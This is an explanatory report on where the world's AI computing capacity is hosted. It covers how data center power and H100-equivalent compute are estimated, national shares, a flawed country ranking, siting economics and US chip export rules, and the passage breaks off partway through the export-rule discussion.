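# Where frontier AI computing capacity is located, country by country, 2024–2026

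## How AI computing capacity is measured and who controls it

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems currently available. Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, train and run them on specialized chips, often from the American firm Nvidia, in data centers that can need as much electricity as a city. A country has leverage over those who use data centers on its territory. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) argues that a country that hosts AI computing capacity is likely to be better placed to impose its rules on AI systems than one that does not. Measuring how much capacity a country hosts requires deciding what counts as a site and which unit to use, then estimating much of what companies do not disclose.

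### Clusters, training and inference

A cluster is a set of chips wired together so they can work on one job. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of the largest sites, counts AI data centers rather than clusters. It defines an AI data center as one or more buildings that run AI chips, share a chip owner or facility operator, and are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart). The buildings don't have to share a network.

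A frontier cluster is one of the largest of its time, and the size needed to qualify rises fast. In mid-2024 the leading data centers had the computing power of about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By November 2026 one campus in Abilene, Texas, had about ten times that.

Developers use these chips both to train models and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. A training run's distance from users doesn't matter because no user is waiting for a reply. Training does need a great many closely connected chips, which is simpler to arrange at a single site because each link between distant sites adds a possible point of failure. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, published with the launch of the database in late 2025, offered a best guess, without much confidence,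 that models would be trained at single sites over the following two years.

Language model inference hardly needs to happen close to users, because sending data takes far less time than generating an answer. A signal moving at two-thirds of the speed of light gets from Texas to New York, some 2,500 km, in 12.5 milliseconds, and to Tokyo in about 50. Generating an answer of 1,000 words takes around 10 seconds. A country with few chatbot users can therefore host large numbers of chips that serve millions of users in other countries. Epoch AI allows for exceptions such as self-driving cars and AI-driven video games, where short delays may matter.

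### Host country, chip owner, facility operator and user

The data center in Abilene, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate data center program, can be attributed to at least four parties. The United States hosts it. Crusoe (2024), an infrastructure company, announced at the outset that it owned the facility and that a firm called Lancium was arranging the land and power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* records that Oracle, the American cloud company, owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

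The state where a data center is located can pass laws that govern it. The facility's operator can switch off power and cooling. The chips' owner decides who may rent them and on what terms, and the user decides what to run on them.

The distinction matters little in law at Abilene, where all four answers are American, but it matters a lot when the same arrangement is in another country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) sets out two grounds on which a government can claim jurisdiction over a data center. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct on its own soil. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own companies wherever they operate, and both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad. Two governments can therefore claim jurisdiction over the same data center.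 Whether a government can turn its claim into control depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between the states.

Richardson and colleagues collected data on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which accounted for 48 percent of the total investment value. The estimate is rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment value. They also counted any company that provides cloud services from a site as an operator, not just the company that runs the facility, so Oracle would count as an operator at Abilene.

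Chip ownership can vary within a single program. Oracle is to own the hardware at most of the US Stargate sites, but the Japanese investment company SoftBank is to own it at two of them, in Texas and Ohio, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Oracle has also begun to offer "bring your own hardware" deals, which its co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk mentioned to investors in September 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. The customer supplies the chips in these deals, so a contract with Oracle no longer necessarily means that Oracle owns them.

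Outsiders know which country hosts an AI computing site more reliably than they know who owns its chips or who uses them. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database, lists 96 sites. It gives a host country for all of them, a chip owner for 86 and a user for 71, and it marks each owner and user as confident, likely or speculative. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as the user of Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, but marks this as speculative. Any breakdown of a developer's capacity by host country is therefore uncertain, because it is often unclear which sites the developer uses.

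### IT power, facility power and H100-equivalents

Companies seldom publish how many chips they have, so analysts mostly start from electricity. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computers in a data center, including storage and networking. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI breaks the total down for a typical site with recent Nvidia hardware at peak operation:

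- each watt for the AI chips becomes 1.53 watts for the servers that contain them;
- equipment outside the servers, such as network switches, multiplies this by 1.14, which gives IT power;
- cooling and other overhead multiply it by a further 1.4, which gives facility power.

The product of the factors is 2.44, so the chips account for about 41 percent of the power the site can draw. For hyperscalers, the very large cloud and internet companies such as Google and Amazon, Epoch assumes a last factor of 1.2 unless it has better evidence.

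Companies choose whether to quote facility power or IT power, so their figures are not always comparable. Crusoe (2025) announced Abilene as a campus with 1.2 gigawatts (GW) of facility power, while Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered 618 megawatts (MW) of IT power there. The next Stargate campus, in Shackelford County, Texas, has a reported IT power of 1.4 GW. Epoch AI puts its facility power at about 2 GW, which makes it 1.7 times as large as Abilene, rather than slightly larger as the 1.4 GW and 1.2 GW figures suggest. Across the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers, IT power totals 15.7 GW and facility power 20.4 GW. Both totals are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

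Power is a poor measure of computing capacity because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch instead measures capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 on 8-bit numbers, the format that, to Epoch's knowledge, developers use for most frontier training runs. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros. Most work cannot use this shortcut, so Epoch halves the figure to 1,979 trillion.

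Google Omaha, which uses several generations of Google's own chips, has about 840 H100e per megawatt of IT power, and Abilene has about 1,240. The projection in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* implies nearly 2,600 for Shackelford, which will open later with newer chips. Two countries with the same number of megawatts may therefore differ threefold in computing capacity. H100e measures theoretical peak performance rather than useful work, and it is a better measure for training than for inference, which often uses shorter number formats.

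### How Epoch AI estimates a site

In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the first step is to find the site, usually through news, company announcements, other databases or social media. According to one press report, Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, but the report didn't include an exact address. The researchers searched satellite images of the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon campus they already knew in Indiana. An AI data center differs from a warehouse in having cooling units outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby.

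A data center in the United States normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators. The application usually gives their number and size, and sometimes includes blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Builders often install enough generators to power the whole site, so the generators' total capacity can help estimate the site's peak power. This estimate is less reliable for the largest campuses, where backup capacity can be well below peak power.

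Then the researchers count cooling units. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the capacity to remove heat sets a limit on the computers. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The formula is

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

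where the overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computers. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The model gives 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit states the water flow, 144,480 gallons per minute, and this converts to nearly the same number.

Last, Epoch works out which chips the site uses. If no company has disclosed this, Epoch looks at which chips the owner was buying and assumes that they go into service about three months after the sale. For example, it estimates that a Google site that opened in early 2026 has a mix of Google's sixth- and seventh-generation chips.

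Based on product specifications alone, true cooling capacity could be double or half the model's estimate. Where Epoch had another reference value, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of it. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch had tuned the model on the same reference data. Epoch estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 500 MW probably has between 360 and 700 MW. That factor covers only power, and a wrong guess about a site's chips adds to the error in its H100e figure. Epoch can also make much larger errors. It once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for a building far too small to use that much.

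The method also works better in the United States than elsewhere. Permit rules vary widely around the world, and builders in China often put the substation under a roof. Amazon's standard buildings, wherever they are, show no obvious cooling fans from above. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide (90 percent confidence interval: 30 to 79 percent). Most of the sites in the database are in the United States.

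### From megawatts to chips at Abilene

Abilene is a good place to check the arithmetic, because several companies have disclosed numbers. Epoch lists 824 MW of IT power there. The chips are of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. NVIDIA gives 720 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for its GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. That is 10 quadrillion per chip with sparsity and 5 without. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a data page from a semiconductor research firm, confirms the 5 quadrillion and adds a maximum draw of 1,200 watts per chip. Epoch's combined overhead for servers and other IT equipment is 1.74, the product of 1.53 and 1.14. So:

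Chips = 824,000 kW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 395,000

H100e = 395,000 × (5,000 ÷ 1,979) ≈ 1.0 million

Epoch's published figure is 1,019,000 H100e. The 2 percent gap comes from the number of chips. Dividing Epoch's figure by the performance ratio gives 403,200 chips, or 50,400 in each of the eight buildings. That is exactly 700 racks of 72 chips and close to Crusoe's design figure of up to 50,000 per building. Some of the buildings probably hold the later B300 chip, which draws slightly more power, but NVIDIA lists the same 8-bit performance per rack for both chips, so the H100e total does not change.

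SemiAnalysis puts the all-in draw at 1.87 kW per chip, including a share of the cooling, far below the 2.9 kW of facility power that Epoch's overheads imply. Crusoe's figures of 1.2 GW for about 400,000 chips work out to about 3 kW each, which is closer to Epoch's figure. This is perhaps because builders must provide enough power for the worst hour of the year.

Power figures can also be used to find errors in announcements. Crusoe wrote of "50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s" per building. An NVL72 is a full rack, so 50,000 of them would need about 7.5 GW in one building. Crusoe evidently meant 50,000 chips.

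### Operating, under construction, announced

A project is operating when its chips are running, under construction when building work is visible, and announced when there is only a public plan or agreement. Epoch includes planned capacity in its database only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely.

Large campuses open one building at a time, but announcements nearly always give the final size, so a "1 GW" site can easily have only 200 MW running for a year or two. Crusoe announced 1.2 GW for Abilene in March 2025. When Oracle (2025) described the campus as "already up and running" that September, one of its eight buildings was in use. By April 2026, Abilene had 206 MW of IT power running, or 288 MW of facility power, about a quarter of the announced capacity. Abilene has been quick compared with Shackelford, which had no chips running in July 2026 and whose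 last buildings Epoch expects at the end of 2028.

Even close observers misjudge how far along a project is. In November 2025, Epoch forecast that Abilene would pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026; it now expects this around November. On April 17, 2026, Epoch counted four buildings as operating. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was running, which is two buildings, and Epoch now dates the other two to late May. That date may still be slightly early, since The Next Web reported in June that Oracle had delivered 42 percent of the campus, and four buildings would be half. The 824 MW in the calculation above is also partly an estimate, because Oracle has confirmed six buildings and Epoch infers the last two from the pace of the earlier ones.

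Some capacity is not built as announced. OpenAI had planned to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 GW but decided to put the added capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took up an adjacent 900 MW site with Crusoe, which changed the user but not the host country.

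## How much of the world's AI compute each country holds

An often-quoted estimate is that the United States hosts about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 percent. These figures are from early 2025 and are shares of a sample that covered 10 to 20 percent of world capacity. Researchers have since found much more of it, but they know far more about the United States than about anywhere else.

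### The 2025 study of AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public data on 501 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025. To qualify, a system had to stand on one campus, use chips suited to training large AI models, and have at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time, a threshold that rose as the leading systems grew. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, with 200,000 chips, so a new system needed about 2,000 chips of the same class. Pilz and colleagues ran automated Google searches, went through existing lists such as the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, and looked up each system's chips, owner and location by hand. The country shares are based on 470 systems and exclude any that existed only as plans.

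The United States had about 75 percent of the combined performance and China 15 percent. Britain, Germany and Japan, which have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their sample covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and they believe it is broadly representative. American systems make up 75 percent of the sample's capacity. If the sample covers 15 percent of the world total, those systems account for only about 11 percent of that total (0.75 × 0.15), and the location of the 85 percent outside the sample is inferred. The sample probably understates the American share because it includes few of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, whose locations Google seldom publicizes. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, mostly TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*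 (2026).

The dataset still exists as Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, but Epoch has deprecated it in favor of its newer database of data centers. In 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, still cited the old American share of almost three-quarters "as of May 2025".

### Epoch AI's sites in late 2026

Epoch AI's newer database started in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. A year later it covered 99 sites. The five largest are all in the United States and together have 28 percent of the database's IT power. Texas has 15 of the sites, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each.

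The database now covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute, roughly triple its share at the start. In September 2026 it covered 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the copy that Globaia (2026) published listed 86 sites with a combined 13.9 million H100e. These figures imply a world total of about 32 million H100e, but the true number could easily be ten million higher or lower. Epoch infers the world total from chip sales, and some of those chips are still in transit or waiting for a building.

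Adding up the sites by country would probably overstate the American share, because Epoch AI's method works better in the United States. Epoch also misses many sites below 100 MW, which together could hold a significant amount of compute, so a country with only small sites may hardly appear. Epoch tries to correct for this by accepting smaller sites abroad than in the United States.

The gap is easiest to measure for China. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counted three Chinese sites among the roughly 60 in Epoch's database in July 2026, and there were still only three out of 86 in September. Globaia's *The Build-out*, an interactive chart of Epoch's data, attributes the low number to the limits of what open sources can verify and cautions against reading the data as a map of where companies build. By early November the database had at least five Chinese sites.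 Four of them, owned by Alibaba, Huawei (two sites) and Envision Galaxy, have a combined 654 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to about 214,000 H100s.

Using sales data, Epoch estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, when buyers worldwide had acquired roughly 20 million H100e. That makes about 1 million H100e, nearly all of it probably in China. The four sites hold about a fifth of that, so Epoch has found a much smaller share of China's capacity than of the world's.

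The estimates for the Chinese sites are also less stable. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, records two revisions within a week for Huawei's site at Wuhu. On November 1, 2026, Epoch raised its estimate from 76,000 to 97,000 H100e because more of the site had come into operation. Five days later it cut the estimate to 53,000 because it had changed its assumption about the chips, while the power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch had assumed that the whole site used one recent Huawei model, and now assumes a mix that includes older Huawei chips and many Nvidia H20s.

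### National shares in power and in H100e

China's share of the world's AI compute more than doubles if one measures it in watts. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, puts China at about 11.5 percent by power and about 5 percent by H100e. Both numbers go back to Epoch's data on chip owners, and both can be right, because Chinese companies get less computing out of each watt. If China has 11.5 percent of the power and 5 percent of the computing, everyone else has 88.5 percent of the power and 95 percent of the computing. China's computing per watt, relative to everyone else's, is then

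(5 ÷ 11.5) ÷ (95 ÷ 88.5) ≈ 0.4

Epoch's site data also support this. The four Chinese sites have about 330 H100 equivalents per megawatt of IT power, while the average across the database in September was about 1,050.

Alibaba's Zhangbei campus, north-west of Beijing, has little computing capacity for its power because of the chips it uses. It has an estimated 213,000 Nvidia H20s, which Nvidia designed to stay within US export controls. Each H20 has only 0.15 times the peak 8-bit performance of an H100, so the campus has 32,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) of capacity with 169 MW of IT power. Abilene has 32 times as much computing capacity with less than five times the power.

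Gigawatts are still the right unit for a government that wants to know how much electricity AI will need, or how fast a country can build. Europe 2031 uses them because its readers plan power grids, and because it mainly compares Europe with the United States, where companies use the same hardware. Europe's share is nearly the same in either unit. If Europe has 5 percent of the world's AI power capacity and its chips are as efficient as American ones, it has about 5.4 percent of the world's AI compute measured in H100 equivalents.

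The 5 percent figure for Europe is rough, and is down from the 6 to 7 percent that analysts reported for early 2025. Europe 2031 compiled a list of European AI data centers of at least 10 MW from press releases, local newspapers and other databases, and expects them to reach about 2 GW by the end of 2026. The same forecast puts the world total at about 30 GW at the start of 2026, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the total would reach 66 GW by the end of the year, and Europe's 2 GW would be about 3 percent of it, well below the 5 percent figure. The list leaves out general-purpose data centers that also contain some AI chips, but Europe 2031 expects those to add little.

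The European and Chinese figures also differ in what they count. The European figure covers data centers on European soil, including those of American companies, while the Chinese figure covers chips that Chinese companies own, wherever those chips are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* has no breakdown by host country, though Epoch thinks that most Chinese-owned chips are in China. Its estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, as a count by host country should, but it also leaves out chips smuggled into China, which such a count should include. The effect of omitting smuggled chips is probably small. Epoch cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s were smuggled in 2024, and 100,000 chips would raise China's share by only half a percentage point even if all of them were H100s.

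China and Europe each hold about 5 percent of the world's AI compute, measured in H100e, which leaves at most about 90 percent for the United States. The Gulf states, India, Japan, Malaysia, Canada and other hosts hold some of that 90 percent, and their current total is the largest unknown. Europe 2031 projects that these countries will reach around 11 percent by the end of the decade. If they already held that much, the United States would have a little under 80 percent. A US share anywhere between 75 and 90 percent fits the evidence.

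### A ranking that counted plans as chips

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, published in August 2025 by the data center company TRG Datacenters, ranks countries very differently. The United States is first with 39.7 million H100 equivalents, and the United Arab Emirates is second with 23.1 million. Saudi Arabia, South Korea, France and India follow. China is seventh with 400,000, although it has 230 clusters in the ranking, more than any other country.

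These totals are impossible. A few months later, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put all the AI chips sold by the main manufacturers at just over 15 million H100e. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million. TRG's figure for the UAE alone is higher than either, and its figures for the ten leading countries add up to 79 million.

TRG's main source was the same dataset that Pilz and colleagues had built. The dataset includes planned clusters along with operating ones, and a status column tells them apart. Epoch AI's version of it from 2025 has a handful of planned projects that account for nearly all of the capacity in five of TRG's top six countries:

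| Country | TRG's total (million H100e) | Largest planned projects in the dataset (million H100e) | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 | 22.5 | 2029–2030 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 | 7.1 | 2028–2031 |
| South Korea | 5.1 | 5.1 | 2028 |
| France | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2028 |
| India | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2027 |

South Korea's fourth place comes from a single proposal for a 3 GW data center. The UAE's second place comes mostly from a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which the dataset lists at 20 million H100e. Epoch described that number as a very rough estimate based on the campus's announced power and its completion year, 2030. That is 4,000 H100e per megawatt, more than three times the figure for Abilene, because Epoch assumed that the campus would use the more efficient chips of 2030, which had not yet been designed when TRG counted them in 2025.

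TRG also appears to have counted some of these plans twice. The 1 GW Stargate UAE project has its own row, with 2.5 million H100e, even though it is part of the 5 GW campus. TRG's total for the UAE is 6.4 GW, more than the campus is meant to have when complete. The American total of 39.7 million H100e includes 20 million from a rumored Meta campus that Epoch marked as "unlikely".

The error is apparent even without the dataset. TRG credits the UAE with 188,000 AI chips, and each would have to equal 123 H100s to reach TRG's total compute figure for the country. Nvidia's B300, one of the most powerful chips on sale at the end of 2025, equals about 2.5 H100s.

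Among TRG's ten countries, the United States has half of the capacity, the UAE 29 percent and China half a percent. Pilz and colleagues counted only the clusters already running in the same data and found that the United States had 75 percent and China 15 percent, with no other country close to either. TRG also counts planned clusters, which lowers China's share because many of its clusters are already running and the largest announced plans in the dataset are for other countries.

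Counts of data centers can also mislead. The United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. But most of them play little or no part in AI, and a small server building counts the same as a campus the size of the one in Abilene.

### All AI compute and frontier compute

Even when measured accurately, a country's share of all AI compute can differ from its share of frontier compute, the part that the leading developers use. Much of the world's AI hardware is used for other work and may be located elsewhere.

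Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These companies often build in other countries, so the figure is not the share located in the United States. It also includes compute that isn't used for frontier AI. All of the companies except Meta rent chips to outside customers, and Google says about half of its machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Google and Meta also use large numbers of chips to choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see.

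Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent. The five largest users, which also include the AI labs inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, companies that run freely available models, and other uses such as recommendation systems and AI for images, biology and robotics.

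Epoch refined these estimates in September. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has a median and a 90 percent range for each lab in December 2025:

| Developer | Median (million H100e) | Range (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
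| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The medians for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100e. Whether this is less than half of the world total depends on how long chips take to start running after they are sold. If the delay is three months, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and the five labs used 38 percent. If it is six months, about 12 million were running, and they used 51 percent. The lower share is more likely because CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported a delay of about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

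The sum leaves out the computing power Microsoft and Amazon use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, which could add as much as 5 percentage points. It also leaves out the leading Chinese developers, because Epoch AI has so far published estimates only for the largest American ones (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

If frontier developers use 40 percent of the world's AI compute, a country with 5 percent of the total could host anywhere from none of the world's frontier compute to an eighth of it (5 ÷ 40), depending on how many of the country's chips those developers use. Under the same assumption, the United States, which Pilz and colleagues estimated has 75 percent of the total, could host anywhere from 38 percent of frontier compute to all of it. The low end would require frontier developers to use every AI chip outside the United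 States, which is far from the case, but national totals alone can't rule it out.

The possible range for a country's share of frontier developers' compute will narrow if those developers use a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. In an illustration by Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute, grow a third faster than the total, and reach about 80 percent within five years. A country with 75 percent of all AI compute would then host at least 69 percent of the two companies' compute, and one with 5 percent would host at most about 6 percent.

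## What decides where a cluster is built

AI companies mostly build where they can get a large supply of electricity soon. Most of the cost of a data center is chips and servers, whose prices are about the same everywhere, and this limits how much the total varies between countries. US export rules limit who can have the chips and where. Distance from users has mattered only a little so far, and mainly for inference.

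### Time to power

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, models the finances of the same 100 MW data center in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the model, a hyperscaler builds on empty land with its own cash and installs Blackwell chips, the generation used at Abilene. It replaces the chips every four years and runs the site for twelve, after which the model values what is left at eight times average yearly earnings. A chip initially rents for $10 an hour and is in use 70 percent of the time. Revenue is the same in every country.

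Time to power, measured from a project's approval to its first running chips, is about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the other countries take two to three years. Each figure is the average of two cases, one where the owner waits for a grid connection and one where it runs the site on its own gas generators until the connection is ready.

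A US data center of this kind is worth about $10 billion over its life. Various setbacks would reduce that as follows:

| Change | Loss of value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Delay of 18 months | 877 |
| Delay of 12 months | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Delay of 6 months | 353 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| Electricity price rises by half | 221 |
| Delay of 3 months | 178 |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with 60 percent passed on to the buyer | 172 |
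| Hot climate (more cooling) | 60 |

A six-month delay costs more than half as much as a one-year delay because the model records spending by year. A longer delay can push the chip purchase into a later year, which offsets some of the loss.

Delay is expensive in the model mainly because income arrives later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues discount future income by about 6 percent a year, so $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth about $570 million less, close to the $543 million in the table. An AI developer that gets its chips a year late may also lose customers to competitors with better models. The report describes this risk, but the $543 million doesn't seem to include it, so a year's delay would probably cost OpenAI more than it would cost a company that only rents out chips.

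But the report's conclusion that time "swamps" every other factor is too strong. A year's delay costs about a quarter more than a doubling of electricity prices, and British industrial electricity costs about three times as much as American. The loss in the table rises in proportion to the price increase, so a tripling would cost about $880 million. The ten months by which Britain trails the United States would cost roughly $500 million, so expensive power may be a bigger handicap for Britain than delay.

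Rankings change easily because the countries are close in value. The UAE is first, with a value 3.5 percent above that of the second-place United States. A further year's delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If it built nine months faster, it would be first. India would rise from fifth to second if it saved a year, and the UAE would fall to fourth if the 2026 war in the region delayed it by a year and a half.

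The UAE's two-month speed advantage is worth about $120 million by the table, or a third of its 3.5 percent lead. The rest must come from other differences, such as taxes and construction costs.

Even the UAE's two-month lead over the United States is doubtful. The UAE estimate depends largely on one campus, Stargate UAE, which was still under construction. The American estimate started from 20 sites in Epoch AI's database, which had taken an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 with grid power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these averages to 18 and 30 months, partly because grid queues have lengthened and partly because the database may overrepresent unusually fast projects. Without that adjustment, the American average would be 19 months, three months shorter than the UAE's. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate-to-high confidence in their American estimate and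 moderate-to-low confidence in the others. The year-and-a-half gap between the United States and Germany is much more likely to be real.

The assumption of equal revenue also matters a great deal, because a 5 percent increase in revenue raises the data center's value by about 8.5 percent, more than the loss from a year's delay. Amazon and Google charge prices within about 10 percent of each other in most of the ten countries, but 23 percent more in South Korea. If a new site there could charge such prices, the country's 40-month wait would matter much less. But a site that trains models or serves users worldwide can't count on higher local prices, so equal revenue is a reasonable assumption for frontier compute.

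The model ranks countries as sites for a single data center and gives little indication of how many each could power. The Gulf states generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States. The 5 GW campus planned in Abu Dhabi would use 44 terawatt-hours a year at full load, more than 5 percent of the region's output. A campus of that size would use about 1 percent of U.S. output.

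### Grid queues and on-site power

Most of the difference in time to power comes from the wait for a grid connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected reported waits for new data centers from the International Energy Agency and local news. These run up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and northern Virginia, five to seven in the United Kingdom, and more than five in the Tokyo region. Waits are under three years in Malaysia and one to three years in the United States as a whole.

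Some of the delay comes from waiting for equipment. Large transformers, which step voltage up or down, take more than two years on average to be delivered in North America, and sometimes five. The way grid operators manage the queue also adds to the delay. Developers often submit speculative or duplicate requests, and industry insiders report that two-thirds of requests are dropped once developers have to pay.

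Rules also affect how fast a grid can add supply. The Texas grid operator connects new power plants before it has finished strengthening the lines, and makes them cut their output when the lines are full. Connection takes two to three years there, compared with a typical five to seven years elsewhere in the country. This is probably one reason Texas has more sites in Epoch AI's database than any other state. In the UAE, officials can direct state-owned utilities to put AI projects first.

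Companies can also generate their own power, usually with gas turbines. This can save a year or more, and developers of about 30 percent of planned US data centers expect to do it. Permits can be quick to get. Texas granted Crusoe a permit for ten turbines at Abilene on January 22, 2025, 11 days after the company applied. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think American timelines would be more like Germany's without this option.

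On-site power has limits, however, especially for the largest clusters. It works well for hundreds of megawatts, but few contractors have experience with gigawatts. It also costs more than grid power in most places, and GE Vernova, one of the main turbine manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. Most operators therefore plan to use it only until they get a grid connection, so a country with a ten-year queue for connections can't rely on it for long.

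### Production costs and trust

Cheap electricity alone does not decide where companies build. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, ranks 85 countries by cost after correcting for energy subsidies. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer, but it has 5 MW of data center capacity and almost no foreign investment in more. Malaysia, India and Brazil, the developing countries that attract the most investment, are in the middle of the ranking.

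The cost of producing computing power differs by only 12 to 20 percent across 85 countries, mainly because electricity is a small part of it. Hardware makes up roughly 90 percent of the cost, and its price is much the same worldwide. A country that halved all the other costs would lower the total by only about 5 percent.

Lokshin then adds the costs of trade between each seller and each buyer. One is network delay, which the model treats as if part of the shipment were lost on the way. Another is a "sovereignty premium", the extra cost a buyer attaches to computing in a country it distrusts. Small premiums are enough to reverse the ranking. For example, a 14 percent premium cancels the advantage of a country that produces 12 percent more cheaply than its competitor. In the model, distrust by buyers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, removes nearly all the export potential of the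 low-cost developing countries.

Borrowing costs add to the problem. If a local operator in a developing country pays 10 percentage points more for capital than a hyperscaler, each hour that a chip runs costs it about $0.29 more. That is about four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers.

Expensive borrowing can't explain why no hyperscaler has built in Kyrgyzstan, because a hyperscaler would bring its own cheap capital. Lokshin's other explanations are weak data protection, unstable regulation, power contracts that investors don't trust, and poor political relations with the buyers' governments. These are plausible but harder to measure than a power price. A small grid could also keep large projects away.

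Under both models, cheap power alone won't attract much AI computing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want governments to shorten permitting and grid queues, while Lokshin puts the priority on credible institutions. The first approach suits Germany, which buyers already trust, but faster permits in Kyrgyzstan would do little to attract buyers who distrust the country.

### Which countries can get the chips

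A country with power and trusted institutions still needs access to the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports of advanced AI chips need a license. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the treatment depended on the destination:

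- A list of allies and partners could receive chips without a license.
- Arms-embargoed countries, including China, faced a presumption of denial for any quantity.
- Every other country had a quota. BIS would normally approve licenses until the country reached it and then refuse them, though small orders were exempt.

Large companies from the United States and certain allied countries could apply for a status that let them build data centers in most of the world without further licenses. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that chips shipped under this status did not count toward the host country's quota. In return, the company had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

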